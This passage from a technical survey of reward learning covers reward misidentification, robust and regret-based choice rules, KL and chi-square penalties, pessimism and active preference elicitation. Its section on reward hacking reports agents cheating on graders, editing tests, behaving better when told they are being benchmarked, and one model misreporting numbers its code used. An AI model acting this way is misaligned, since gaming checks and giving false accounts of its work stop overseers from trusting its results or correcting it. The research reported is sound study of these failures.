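A reward model can also predict people's choices for the wrong reason. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward models for three simulated robot tasks, using 52,326 comparisons for each. A known reward function generated the preferences, and the inputs included all the information needed to infer that function.

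| Task | Accuracy on test comparisons | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feed a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In the training data for the feeding task, the spoon almost always approached the patient's mouth from the front. The reward model learned to favour a lower signed distance to the mouth, which keeps falling after the spoon passes the mouth. The robot therefore moved the spoon towards the back of the patient's head. The optimisation itself worked, since this behaviour scored 277 under the learned reward, while a policy trained on the true reward scored only 124.

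### Missing information and lost information

Only some of these failures come from the limits of feedback, and different causes need different remedies. In the feeding task, the feedback contained very little of the necessary information. Signed and absolute distance lead to the same preferences as long as the spoon stays in front of the mouth, so only comparisons with the spoon behind the head could separate them.

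In the reaching task, the policy improved greatly when Tien and colleagues removed irrelevant inputs, such as the angles of the robot's joints. Accuracy on test comparisons also rose slightly, so the comparisons must have contained some evidence that those inputs did not matter, but training did not use it.

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, larger reward models trained on the same 90,000 comparisons also led to higher true rewards. Going through the same comparisons four times instead of once brought no improvement, however, while using four times as many comparisons brought a substantial one.

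If a learner makes errors on familiar comparisons and another learner does better on the same data, the errors suggest that the first learner is losing information. Disagreement that appears only on unfamiliar replies suggests that the data left the matter open, but this inference is less secure because a better learner might have generalised correctly from the same data. The lists in Eisenstein and colleagues' dialogues are hard to classify. Several reward models rewarded them, although the data offered little reason to do so, since lists were about as common among rejected replies as among preferred ones.

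Asking people about the feature directly can help. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared how people and reward models judged replies altered to change a particular feature, and found that the models often relied on such features more than people did. People could therefore provide information about these features, even if the original dataset did not make it clear.

A badly written automatic grader is a different problem again. If a grader scores a coding agent by the number of tests it passes, and the agent edits the tests, the developers already know they did not want this. They failed to express it in the score, and they can find the mistake without further study of human preferences.

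### Reward hacking in current systems

Most recent measurements of frontier systems concern this last kind of failure. In December 2026 the AI safety firm Gray Swan published a comparison of how often AI agents fool a scoring system instead of doing the task properly. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of cases and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. In one example, an agent that had to free up shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using.

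This wide range shows that capable models do not inevitably cheat often, but the models with low rates may not have learned what people want, since developers can train a system to avoid familiar kinds of cheating. A system may also behave differently when it recognises a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a tentative experiment in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of attempts at one task. The rate fell to 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, with rates of 57% and 53%. Across the whole benchmark, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of attempts, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5, the next best model. But in some solutions, Fable 5.2 misreported the numbers its own code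 used.

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested frontier models in small grid worlds where the visible score deliberately omitted a safety objective. Without any training on these tasks, the models scored well on the visible reward and worse on the hidden objective. The paper concludes that reward hacking results structurally from capable models optimising imperfect objectives. The experiment supports a narrower claim, because a model could do well on the hidden objective only by guessing what the designers cared about. The paper also finds that behaviour that looked safe sometimes came from misunderstanding the task.

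## How can a system choose well while several rewards remain possible?

A system could consider all the rewards that fit the feedback, rather than optimising just one, and look for a choice that turns out reasonably well whichever reward is right. There are several ways to make this precise, and they sometimes lead to opposite actions.

### Four rules for choosing

Suppose the job applicant asks the assistant to send the letter, and the assistant can either send it unchanged or rewrite it first. Two rewards fit the feedback. R₁ describes an applicant who wants all the help they can get, and R₂ describes one who would rather use their own words. Sending the letter unchanged is worth 0 under both rewards, while rewriting it is worth 10 under R₁ and −1 under R₂.

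| Rule | How the options compare | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Trust one fitted reward | Rewriting is worth 10 if R₁ fits slightly better, and −1 if R₂ does | Depends on the fit |
| Average over a prior, with probability p for R₁ | Rewriting is worth 11p − 1 on average | Rewrite if p is above 9% |
| Maximise the worst-case reward | Worst cases: 0 unchanged, −1 rewritten | Send unchanged |
| Minimise the worst-case regret | Worst cases: 10 unchanged, 1 rewritten | Rewrite |

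Trusting the fitted reward ignores how well the alternative fit the feedback. Averaging takes this into account, but someone has to supply p, and if the feedback cannot distinguish R₁ from R₂, no amount of data will correct a bad choice of p. The last two rules need no probabilities. The worst-case reward rule depends only on the possible loss of 1, while the worst-case regret rule also depends on the gain of 10 that the applicant could miss. If the assistant may choose at random, rewriting the letter with probability 10/11 lowers the worst-case regret further, to 0.91.

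When feedback consists of comparisons, the worst-case reward rule can depend on something the feedback does not determine, which is the constant added to each reward. Adding 20 to both options under R₂ changes no comparison, but it raises the worst case for rewriting to 10, so the rule now recommends rewriting. Regret stays the same because it depends only on differences within one reward. Developers who use worst-case reward therefore need a common zero point. A natural choice is the value of a reference policy, such as the starting model. The rule then maximises the guaranteed improvement over that policy.

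Choosing by regret has a different weakness, since the choice can depend on options the system rejects. Suppose the assistant could also hand the letter back to the applicant to redo, which is worth −20 under R₁ and 15 under R₂. The worst-case regret is now 15 for sending the letter unchanged, 16 for rewriting it and 30 for handing it back. The new option has the highest worst-case regret, yet adding it switches the choice from rewriting the letter to sending it unchanged.

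### What the missing information costs

Lazzati and Metelli (2025) generalize the worst-case approach in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. They treat each piece of feedback as a constraint on the true reward, such as "this path is worth no more than that one" or "this demonstration is within t of the best possible". The feasible set F contains every reward that meets all the constraints.

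Whether a choice is good depends on how the learned information will be used, so each use has its own loss L(r, x). This loss measures how bad the choice x would be if r were the true reward.

| Use | What one chooses | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Acting | A policy | Its regret under r |
| Imitating someone | A policy | How far its return under r is from that person's |
| Estimating how strongly someone prefers one policy to another | A number | How far it is from the true difference in return |
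| Recovering the reward | A reward function | Its distance from r |

The robust choice is the x with the smallest worst-case loss, and that loss is the "uninformativeness" of the feedback for the use in question:

uninformativeness = min over x of (max over r in F of L(r, x))

For deciding what to do with the applicant's letter, the uninformativeness is 1, or 0.91 if the assistant may choose at random.

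This gives a graded version of Skalse and colleagues' condition that all feasible rewards must lead to the same choice. Suppose two actions are worth 1 and 0 under one feasible reward, and 0.95 and 1 under another. The condition fails because the best action differs between the two rewards, but always taking the first action loses at most 0.05, which may be acceptable.

It also means that developers who train a policy on a reward function may do best with one that the feedback has ruled out. Suppose the applicant wants either a complete rewrite or no changes at all. One feasible reward gives these options 1 and 0, the other gives them 0 and 1, and both give a light edit 0.5. Training on either reward could lead to a regret of 1, while the light edit has a regret of 0.5 under both. A reward that reliably leads to the light edit has to rank it above the other two options, but neither feasible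 reward does, nor does any weighted average of them. Lazzati and Metelli note that research on reward learning has concentrated on finding a reward inside the feasible set.

No single algorithm can solve every problem of this kind efficiently. Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm, Rob-ReL, addresses one of them, estimating how strongly someone prefers policy π₁ to policy π₂. It accepts near-optimal demonstrations and noiseless comparisons of paths or policies.

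1. Estimate from recorded behaviour how often each policy visits each situation and takes each action. For demonstrations, also explore the environment to learn what the demonstrator could have done instead.
2. Search the feasible set for the rewards that give the smallest difference in return, m, and the largest, M. The search alternates between adjusting the reward and adjusting the penalties for breaking the constraints.
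3. Return the midpoint (M + m)/2 as the estimate and (M − m)/2 as its largest possible error.

In the demonstration, a car drives for five steps along a three-lane road with balls, squares and triangles on it. A simulated person, Alice, values these objects at 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. From six pieces of her feedback, the learner must estimate how much she prefers always steering right to always steering left. The feasible differences run from −0.62 to 1.02, so the learner chooses the midpoint, 0.20, which can be wrong by at most 0.82. The true difference is 0.39. A learner that relied on an arbitrary feasible reward could be wrong by up to 1.64.

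The feedback does not even establish that Alice prefers the right. But if the car had to commit to one side, steering right would minimise worst-case regret, because Alice would lose at most 0.62, compared with up to 1.02 if the car steered left.

Lazzati and Metelli prove that, with high probability, Rob-ReL's error exceeds the uninformativeness by at most ε, and that it reports the uninformativeness itself to within ε. Up to constants and logarithms, the number of recorded paths this takes for each policy is at most

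S · A · H⁵ / (ε² · ξ²)

for S situations, A actions and H steps. The number ξ is the room to spare with which some reward meets every constraint. No reward can make a demonstration better than optimal, so the guarantee does not cover demonstrations that the learner takes to be exactly optimal. It is also very loose. For the toy road, with 12 situations and 3 actions, ε = ξ = 0.1 gives about 1.1 billion paths. The demonstration avoided this cost by giving the algorithm the exact policies and the exact rules of the road.

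### A proxy that is only correlated with the truth

Operations researchers have long studied planning against the worst case. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) describes a field, active since the mid-2000s, that treats such planning as a game against an imaginary opponent who picks the least favourable model the evidence allows. Efficient methods usually let the opponent pick the worst case separately in each situation. If each of 100 steps could be overrated by 1, the opponent can then pick a model in which all 100 are overrated, so the resulting plans are very cautious.

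*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) limits the opponent with a constraint on the reward as a whole. Developers have a proxy, such as a fitted reward model, and a reference policy. They assume that the proxy and the true reward have correlation ρ over the situations and actions the reference policy produces. The set of possible rewards contains every reward with that correlation to the proxy. Cassidy Laidlaw and others introduced this assumption in 2025 and define reward hacking as optimising such a proxy and getting less true reward than the reference policy does.

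To find the worst case, we rescale the proxy P and the true reward R to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy. Let w be how often the new policy takes an action in a situation divided by how often the reference policy does, and let E₀ be the average over the reference policy's behaviour.

1. The new policy's true reward is E₀[w · R], because multiplying by w converts one policy's frequencies into the other's.
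2. Split the change in behaviour into a part that follows the proxy and a remainder: w − 1 = g · P + W. Here g is the new policy's average proxy reward. The chi-square distance between the policies is χ² = E₀[(w − 1)²], so the remainder W has a standard deviation of √(χ² − g²).
3. Split the true reward in the same way: R = ρ · P + √(1 − ρ²) · Z. Nothing is known about Z except that it has an average of 0, a standard deviation of 1 and no correlation with P.
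4. Multiplying the two and averaging gives ρ · g + √(1 − ρ²) · E₀[W · Z]. The worst Z is the exact opposite of W, so it penalises whatever the new policy does more often for reasons that the proxy does not explain.

The improvement in true reward over the reference policy, in standard deviations, is therefore at least

ρ · g − √(1 − ρ²) · √(χ² − g²)

Liu and colleagues derive this bound with Lagrange multipliers and train the policy to maximise it. With a correlation of 0.8 and a proxy gain of 1, the guaranteed improvement is 0.8 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.2 at a chi-square distance of 2. It turns negative at a distance of about 2.8 and falls to 0.8 − 0.6 × 2 = −0.4 at a distance of 5. If the new policy does anything that the reference policy never does, the distance is infinite and there is no guarantee.

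For example, the reward model that gave 10 points to a promise of certain success has a correlation of 0.98 with the true reward on the starting model's replies. A policy that always sends the warning has a guaranteed improvement of 0.93 standard deviations, close to the true figure of 1.0. A policy that always makes the promise has a far higher learned reward, but its chi-square distance is about 10,000 and its guarantee is −3.0, which is also what it would really earn.

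### Comparison with ORPO

Laidlaw and others proposed their own remedy, called Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO). In the same units, it maximises

g − √(1 − ρ²) · √χ²

The two formulas are positive for exactly the same policies, namely those with g above √(1 − ρ²) · √χ². They therefore identify the same policies as sure to beat the reference policy, but they can rank those policies differently. For example, suppose the correlation is 0.8, one policy has a proxy gain of 1 and a distance of 1, and another has a gain of 2 and a distance of 6. ORPO ranks the second policy higher, with scores of 0.40 and 0.53. The max-min method ranks the first higher because their guaranteed improvements are 0.80 and 0.75.

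Liu and colleagues compared the methods in five simulated tasks, each with a known flaw in the proxy. In traffic control, the proxy rewards speed, while the true reward depends on commuting time. In pandemic management, the proxy leaves out political costs. In blood glucose control, the proxy measures the patient's expected cost rather than health. In a small garden, the proxy rewards standing at the sprinkler as well as watering tomatoes. In the RLHF task, a language model with 70 million parameters provides the proxy and one with 8 billion provides the "true" reward.

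| Task | True reward: reference | True reward: ORPO | True reward: max-min | Worst case: ORPO | Worst case: max-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −750 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | −12.0 | −12.8 | −11.0 | −5.3 million | −63 |
| Glucose | −79,700 | −49,700 | −48,200 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Tomatoes | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 | −1.51 | −1.37 |
| RLHF | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 | −1.84 | −0.10 |

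In every task, the max-min policies have a better worst case and beat the reference policy on the true reward. ORPO earned more true reward in three of the five tasks, but it had an advantage because its settings were those that did best on the true reward, which developers would not know in practice.

In the worst-case columns, the reference policy scores exactly 0, so a method that maximised the worst case could always score at least 0 by leaving that policy unchanged. All five max-min policies score below 0. Training therefore did not find the policy with the best worst-case score. The lower bound also does not guarantee an improvement in any of the five tasks, so the theorem does not explain the improvements in true reward.

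Part of the difficulty is estimating w, which requires training a second network to tell the two policies' behaviour apart. This network's errors are largest for rare behaviour, where they matter most. When Liu and colleagues trained it more thoroughly for ORPO, the worst-case reward in the traffic task improved from −19,600 to −13,500, but the true reward fell from −666 to −799.

### Removing harmless variants

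A set of possible rewards can be large even if the optimal behaviour doesn't vary much across it. Potential shaping, for example, can change a reward substantially without changing which behaviour is optimal.

Liu, Summa and colleagues (2026) argue in *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning* that such variants interfere with robust training. In their example, two actions lead to the same place and have rewards r₁ and r₂, each between 0 and 1. Shaping adds the same amount to both, so only the difference r₁ − r₂ affects which action is better. The possible rewards fill a square, but all the points on a diagonal line where r₁ − r₂ is constant rank the actions the same way.

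Training usually searches for the worst reward in small steps, each based on a noisy estimate from a limited number of attempts. In theory, no step should go along a diagonal, but noise pushes the search in that direction. The search can then use many steps on rewards that pose no real threat, or stop too early. The remedy is to search only one representative from each group of equivalent rewards. Liu, Summa and colleagues prove that this leaves every policy's worst-case reward unchanged, and they report higher returns, faster training and smaller losses when the rewards shift.

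The proof relies on an easily missed convention that shaping must not change the total reward from the starting point. The paper's own example violates this convention if the task ends after the one action. In the full square, the worst case is a reward of 0 for both actions, so all policies are equally good. But the worst-case rule always picks the second action if the representatives are the rewards with r₂ = 0, and picks each action with equal probability if they are the rewards with an average of 0. The answers differ because of the added constant that already caused trouble in the case of the applicant's letter. Fixing the value of the starting point or using regret removes the problem.

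### What a penalty protects against

The KL penalty in RLHF looks like a simple brake on training, but it is also a form of worst-case reasoning, as several researchers have shown. For a learned reward r̂, a true reward r and any policy π, a standard inequality gives

E_π[r] ≥ E_π[r̂] − β · D(π ‖ π₀) − β · ln E₀[exp((r̂ − r)/β)]

where D uses natural logarithms and E₀ is now an average over the starting model's replies. The first two terms on the right are the RLHF objective. If the average inside the last term is at most 1, the objective is a lower bound on the true reward. In fact, it is exactly the worst case over all the rewards that meet this condition.

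In the promise example, that average is 1.01 when β is 2, so the condition nearly holds. The ideal policy then has a guaranteed true reward of 1.55, just above the starting model's 1.50. When β is 1, the average is 3.2 and the guarantee falls to 0.82. This matches the earlier result, where the policy trained with β = 2 beat the starting model and the one trained with β = 1 did not.

The condition involves an exponential of the error, so a few very large errors are enough to violate it. A chi-square penalty needs only a weaker condition. If the average squared error on the starting model's replies is ε², the average error on the new policy's replies is at most ε · √(1 + χ²), however the errors are distributed. The chi-square penalty is also much more sensitive to rare replies. In the earlier example, where a policy gives a one-in-a-trillion reply once in 100,000 attempts, the KL divergence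 is tiny, but the chi-square distance is 100.

The same sensitivity makes chi-square penalties large for good changes too. Raising the frequency of a useful warning from 1% to 90% gives a KL divergence of 3.8 and a chi-square distance of 80. No penalty based only on frequencies can distinguish good rare replies from bad ones.

### Pessimism when data is limited

So far, several rewards have remained possible because even unlimited feedback could not rule them out. Limited data has a similar effect, because many rewards are compatible with a small sample. Pessimism applies the worst-case rule to this set of compatible rewards. The system picks the reply with the highest lower confidence bound, a value that the true reward is unlikely to fall below, rather than the reply with the highest estimated reward.

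Suppose people rate three replies directly, and individual ratings have a standard deviation of 2.

| Reply | Average rating | Number of ratings | Standard error | Lower bound (two standard errors below) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.6 | 4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| B | 2.0 | 100 | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| C | 1.5 | 400 | 0.1 | 1.3 |

A system that trusts the averages chooses A, while a pessimistic system chooses B. The case for pessimism gets stronger as the number of options grows. If 100 replies each have a true value of 1 and four ratings, the highest average among them will be about 3.5 by chance, and a system that trusts averages will choose that reply over B.

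The benefit follows from a short chain of inequalities. Let b be the distance between the estimate and the lower bound for the truly best reply. If no estimate is off by more than its own margin, then

reward of the chosen reply ≥ its lower bound ≥ lower bound of the best reply ≥ reward of the best reply − 2b

The regret is therefore at most 2b, whatever the margins of the other replies. If B is truly the best reply, the regret is at most 0.8. If A is, it could be as high as 4. So a pessimistic system needs good data only about the best reply, while a system that trusts its estimates needs good data about every reply that might look best by accident. This distinction between covering a single policy and covering all policies is central to the theory in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025), a survey of learning from recorded data.

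Longer tasks can make the margins enormous. The simplest way to evaluate a new policy from old records is to give more weight to the recorded paths that the new policy would be likely to follow. If the old policy chose at random between two actions and the new one always takes a particular action, only one path in 2^H matches over H steps, or about one in a million at 20 steps. Jiang and Xie call this the curse of horizon. Methods that estimate the value of each situation can avoid it, because many paths pass through the same situations, but these methods need further assumptions about the form of those values.

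When the data consists of comparisons, which leave the zero point open, the lower bound has to apply to the gain over a reference. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, do this for whole policies. They assume that each learned reward equals the true reward plus independent normal noise, with a variance σ² that differs from reply to reply. The estimated gain from moving from π₀ to π is then uncertain by

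√(Σ σ²(y) · (π(y) − π₀(y))²)

and their objective subtracts a multiple of this quantity from the estimated gain. Changing how often the system sends a reply costs more if the reply's score is unreliable.

Banerjee and colleagues prove that a policy with this kind of variance-weighted limit is no more likely to end up below the starting policy than one with an ordinary limit. In a simulated choice between three options, where the worst option had the least reliable estimate, the ordinary method ended up below the starting policy 39% of the time, compared with 0.15% for the variance-weighted method. The result concerns the risk of getting worse, not the average gain, and they acknowledge that the ordinary method can earn more when the estimates are accurate.

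For training language models, they multiply each reply's contribution to the KL penalty by its variance. They give the resulting policy as proportional to π₀ · exp(r̂/(βσ²)), which leaves something out. Solving the problem exactly gives

π = π₀ · exp((r̂ − c)/(βσ²) − 1)

where c is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The difference matters because the first formula changes if every reward rises by 10, which no comparison of replies could detect, while in the second c rises by 10 as well and the policy stays the same.

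They trained 80 policies with each method for several combinations of language models and sources of reward, and the true rewards of the variance-aware policies varied less. For GPT-2, the variances came from ten reward models trained on the same data. These variances miss errors that all ten models share, so pessimism based on them cannot guard against those errors. Earlier experiments with ensembles found that policies exploit such shared errors.

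### The price of caution

Critics of worst-case methods can object that caution reduces performance and that the guarantees hold only if the set of candidate rewards contains the true one. A wider set is more likely to contain the true reward, but it may leave the reference policy as the only one the method can recommend. For example, when the correlation between the proxy and the true reward is 0.1, the max-min guarantee is positive only if χ² is less than 1.01 times g². Since χ² is never smaller than g², the policy must follow the proxy almost perfectly or not change at all.

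Lazzati and Metelli point out that a stronger assumption about the demonstrator, for example that she is optimal rather than nearly optimal, narrows the set of possible rewards and so never raises the calculated worst-case loss. But if the assumption is false, the real loss can exceed the calculated worst case, and there is no way to tell from the result.

Both drawbacks appear in the experiments by Liu and colleagues, who trained max-min policies with nine assumed correlations from 0.1 to 0.9. Seven of the nine policies earned less true reward than the reference policy in the traffic task, and six did in the pandemic task. The good results in the table come from choosing the correlation well. The choice did not use the true reward, which is encouraging, but it required training a policy for every candidate value.

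Developers can also measure the correlation, because it depends only on the reference policy's ordinary behaviour, which people can judge in the usual way. If 100 such judgements show a correlation of 0.8, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.72 to 0.86. Using the lower end reduces the guaranteed improvement in the earlier example from 0.2 to 0.02, so even moderate uncertainty about the correlation can remove most of the benefit.

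A better way to address the concern about excessive caution is to use what is known about the reward's structure. Liu and colleagues also trained policies under the assumption that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, with no negative weights. This assumption excludes bizarre rewards that no person could have. The true reward rose from −750 to −675 in the traffic task and from −11.0 to −9.9 in the pandemic task. The worst case over weighted sums of the proxy's features was positive in both tasks (0.20 and 0.65), so under this assumption the policies were guaranteed to beat the reference policy.

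But the true rewards in these tasks depend on commuting time and political cost, features that the proxy lacks. When Liu and colleagues recalculated the worst case with the true features, it fell to −0.12 and −0.17. The guarantee no longer held because the assumption behind it was wrong. The policies still did well on the actual true reward, which was far from the worst case.

Another reply is that a system can be cautious without preparing for the worst possible reward. Lazzati and Metelli mention earlier work that replaces the average over a prior with a measure of risk, such as the average over only the worst part of the distribution. Suppose the assistant gives R₁ a probability of 90% and R₂ a probability of 10%. Over the worst 20% of cases, rewriting the letter is worth −1 half the time and 10 the other half, for an average of 4.5, so the assistant should rewrite it. Over the worst 10%,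 rewriting is worth −1, so the assistant should leave the letter alone. Developers can adjust the percentage to the stakes, although this approach again requires a prior.

Worst-case regret also avoids some excessive caution, because it counts a missed opportunity as a loss. Liu and colleagues suggest using it when the correlation itself is unknown, though they have not tested this. Developers would compare each policy's guarantee with the best guarantee available at each possible correlation, then choose the policy whose largest shortfall is smallest. If even the best choice has a large worst-case regret, no rule for choosing will help much, and the developers need more feedback.

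## Which questions, signals and written instructions carry the most information?

Developers who need more feedback can ask more informative questions, record more than the answers, or write down what they want.

### Choosing the next question

In active preference learning, the learner assigns a probability to each possible reward function and calculates how much each available question would reduce its uncertainty on average. It selects the question with the largest expected reduction, updates the probabilities based on the answer, and repeats.

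Suppose the assistant has found several mistakes in the applicant's letter, and four rewards are equally likely.

| What the applicant wants | Value of correcting the mistakes | Value of leaving them |
|---|---|---|
| To save time | 4 | 0 |
| To impress the employer | 4 | 0 |
| To learn by seeing the corrections | 4 | 0 |
| To learn by finding the mistakes alone | −2 | 0 |

The assistant could ask whether the applicant cares more about this job or about learning to write, which splits the four rewards evenly. Or it could ask whether the applicant wants to find the mistakes alone, which separates the last reward from the other three. If the applicant answers without error, the first question provides 1 bit and the second provides 0.81 bits, because the answer to the second rules out only one reward three times out of four.

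If the applicant gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, the information is

I(R; answer) = H(answer) − average of H(answer | R)

The first question splits the probability evenly, so it provides 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. The second question gets a "yes" 30% of the time (0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1), so it provides 0.88 − 0.47 = 0.41 bits. The assistant therefore asks the first question. If the applicant says "learning", the probability of each of the two rewards about learning rises from 25% to 45%, and the probability of each of the other two falls to 5%.

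Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, point out that the first term measures how unsure the learner is about the answer, and the second how unsure the person is. A good question is therefore hard for the learner to predict but easy for the person to answer. An older method, volume removal, can choose questions that are hard for the person too. When used to learn how fast a robot arm should move, it might offer a choice between 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second, which few people could tell apart. Bıyık and colleagues prove that a question with two identical options gets the highest possible score under volume removal, although its answer provides no information.

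### Information that would change the decision

The assistant does not need to know everything about the applicant, only whether to correct the letter. *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation* (2019) uses a standard measure for this purpose, the expected value of information:

value of a question = expected reward of the best choice after the answer − expected reward of the best choice now

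Before any question is asked, correcting the letter has an expected reward of (4 + 4 + 4 − 2)/4 = 2.5. The question about the job or learning provides more information than the other question, but it doesn't raise the expected reward, because the assistant would correct the letter whatever the answer. An error-free answer to the other question raises the expected reward to 0.75 × 4 = 3, a gain of 0.5.

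However, valuing one question at a time can miss questions that help only when repeated. If the applicant answers correctly only 60% of the time, a single "yes" raises the probability of the last reward to 33%, and correcting the letter is still the better choice. The question has no value by this measure, so the assistant would never ask it, even though five "yes" answers in a row would change its decision. The information measure still gives the question 0.02 bits.

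Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, show that the questions that most reduce uncertainty about rewards can differ from those that reduce worst-case regret fastest. They generated 20 random tasks, each with 50 unknown rewards, and asked a simulated user questions such as "Is this reward at least 5?" One strategy always asked about the reward with the widest range of possible values, and it reduced the total width of the ranges to 15.6% of the original. Another asked about the rewards that mattered most to the policy with the lowest worst-case regret or to the strongest competing policy. It left 67.8% of the width but reduced worst-case regret faster, to zero after fewer than 100 questions on average.

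A learner can also waste questions by asking about situations where a person's behaviour is hardest to predict. If someone likes tea and coffee equally and picks at random, their next choice remains unpredictable no matter how often the learner watches. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025) show in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that, for this reason, an earlier method can keep asking for the same useless demonstration forever. Their method looks for demonstrations that reveal how much worse the learner's current policy is than the best one.

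But questions chosen for one decision may not prepare a learner well for another. The second strategy in Regan and Boutilier's experiment never asked about most of the rewards, some of which could matter in a different task. In *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024) let developers decide which differences between rewards matter, for example only those that change the ranking of behaviours. They report that this works better than ordinary information gain, including in a robotics task where the learned reward had to transfer to a new setting.

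### Asking about what earlier feedback missed

People who demonstrate a task often neglect part of it. Someone who shows a robot how to carry a cup of coffee may keep it away from the laptop but forget about the person sitting nearby. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, a study from October 2026, direct the robot's questions at such gaps:

1. The robot estimates from the demonstrations which features the person taught well and which they neglected. A language model judges which features are irrelevant to the task.
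2. The robot keeps what it learned about the well-taught features, discards its conclusions about the neglected ones, and assumes that irrelevant features have weights near zero.
3. It chooses comparisons by information gain. Most of its uncertainty now concerns the neglected features, so the options tend to differ in those.
4. It can also tell the person which features to concentrate on.

In simulations with 20 combinations of neglected features, this method beat standard active learning by an average of 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten. The largest gap in a single case was 30.8%. Telling the simulated person what to concentrate on helped at first, but performance later declined when only one feature was neglected. Answers about the distance to a person do not, on their own, show how to weigh that distance against everything else.

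Twelve people then answered ten comparisons for each of two tasks under four conditions. Both the corrected starting beliefs and the explanations significantly improved the learned reward, and each helped more when combined with the other. Participants found the questions easier with explanations but did not significantly prefer them. Merker and colleagues told the robot which features had been neglected, so the study did not test whether it could identify them itself. In the simulations, a robot that wrongly classed a well-taught feature as neglected discarded good information and started out worse.

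Choosing comparisons carefully may matter less for language models. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) compares an active method for DPO with random selection on equal budgets, and its title summarises the result. This is possibly because comparisons between a strong model's own replies are already informative. Careful selection should help most when informative questions are rare, as in the earlier example where only 1% of requests involved an embarrassing mistake.

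### Combining sources

A second source of feedback is useful only for what the first left open. For a reward R and two sources X and Y,

I(R; X, Y) = I(R; X) + I(R; Y | X)

Watching someone work late on another hundred nights will not show whether they enjoy the work or want a promotion, but asking them to choose between an evening's work with no hope of promotion and an evening off could. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) therefore starts with demonstrations and refines the result with comparisons. This works less well if the demonstrations mislead the learner, because it must use its first questions to correct its mistakes. Merker and colleagues designed their method to avoid this problem.

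Watching someone in two environments can have the same benefit. Let u be the applicant's reward for an interview and w the reward for a rejection. If noisy choices show that applying is worth 0 at even odds and 8 when the chance of an interview is 90%, then

0.5u + 0.5w = 0 and 0.9u + 0.1w = 8

The only solution is u = 10 and w = −10. If the second environment had offered a 51% chance instead, the solution would still be unique, but an error of 0.1 in the second measurement would change u by 5. At 90%, the same error changes u by only 0.125. Environments are therefore most informative when they differ substantially in the ways that matter. Bajgar and colleagues mention work from 2024 in which the learner chooses the environment for each demonstration.

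### What response times add

People usually decide faster when they have a strong preference. Psychologists explain this with the drift-diffusion model, in which evidence for the two options accumulates with random fluctuations until it reaches a threshold for one of them. A larger difference in reward, Δ, makes the evidence drift faster. In a simple version, the choices follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, and

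Δ = average choice / (2 × average time)

where a choice counts as +1 for one reply and −1 for the other.

| Difference in reward | Chance of picking the better reply | Average time (in the model's units) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 0.23 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.05 |
| 20 | over 99.99999% | 0.025 |

When the difference doubles from 10 to 20, the choices hardly change, but the average response time halves. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) bases a learning method on this ratio and proves that, under mild conditions, the method's objective uniquely identifies the true preference model.

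Anything else that takes time easily distorts the formula's estimates. If reading the replies adds 1 unit to every response, the estimates for differences of 10 and 20 become 0.48 and 0.49. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) offers a method that tolerates small errors in the timing model, but reading a long reply may take much longer than deciding about it. People also differ in how much evidence they want before answering, and someone who waits for twice as much would appear to have preferences half as strong.

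Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, use response times to adapt to new people. Their model takes a few of a person's past choices and predicts the next one without further training. They prove that with choices alone, one simple transformer can remain wrong about some people even with unlimited data. This transformer averages each person's choices and applies the same linear formula to everyone, but average choices are not a linear function of reward.

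Suppose people put different weights on a single feature. A weight of 1 gives an average choice of 0.46, and a weight of 4 gives 0.96. Multiplying the average choice by 2.16 gives the correct weight for the first person but only 2.1 for the second, which predicts a choice probability of 89% when the true one is 98%. Dividing each person's average choice by their average response time gives exactly twice their weight, so a single linear formula works for everyone.

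Sun and colleagues call adaptation from choices alone "fundamentally impossible", which is a stronger claim than their theorem supports. In the example, an average choice of 0.96 can only come from a weight of about 4, so a learner that used a nonlinear formula could recover the weight from the choices, even though this transformer cannot.

The experiments also included GPT-2, a small language model from 2019 that the theorem does not cover. The real data came from 42 people choosing between gambles over snacks, and the model received 16 past choices.

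| People whose choices GPT-2 predicted | Accuracy from choices | Accuracy from choices and times |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, similar to those in training | 92.5% | 90.5% |
| Simulated, different from those in training | 69.4% | 87.5% |
| Real, similar to those in training | 67.5% | 71.0% |
| Real, different from those in training | 63.1% | 70.5% |

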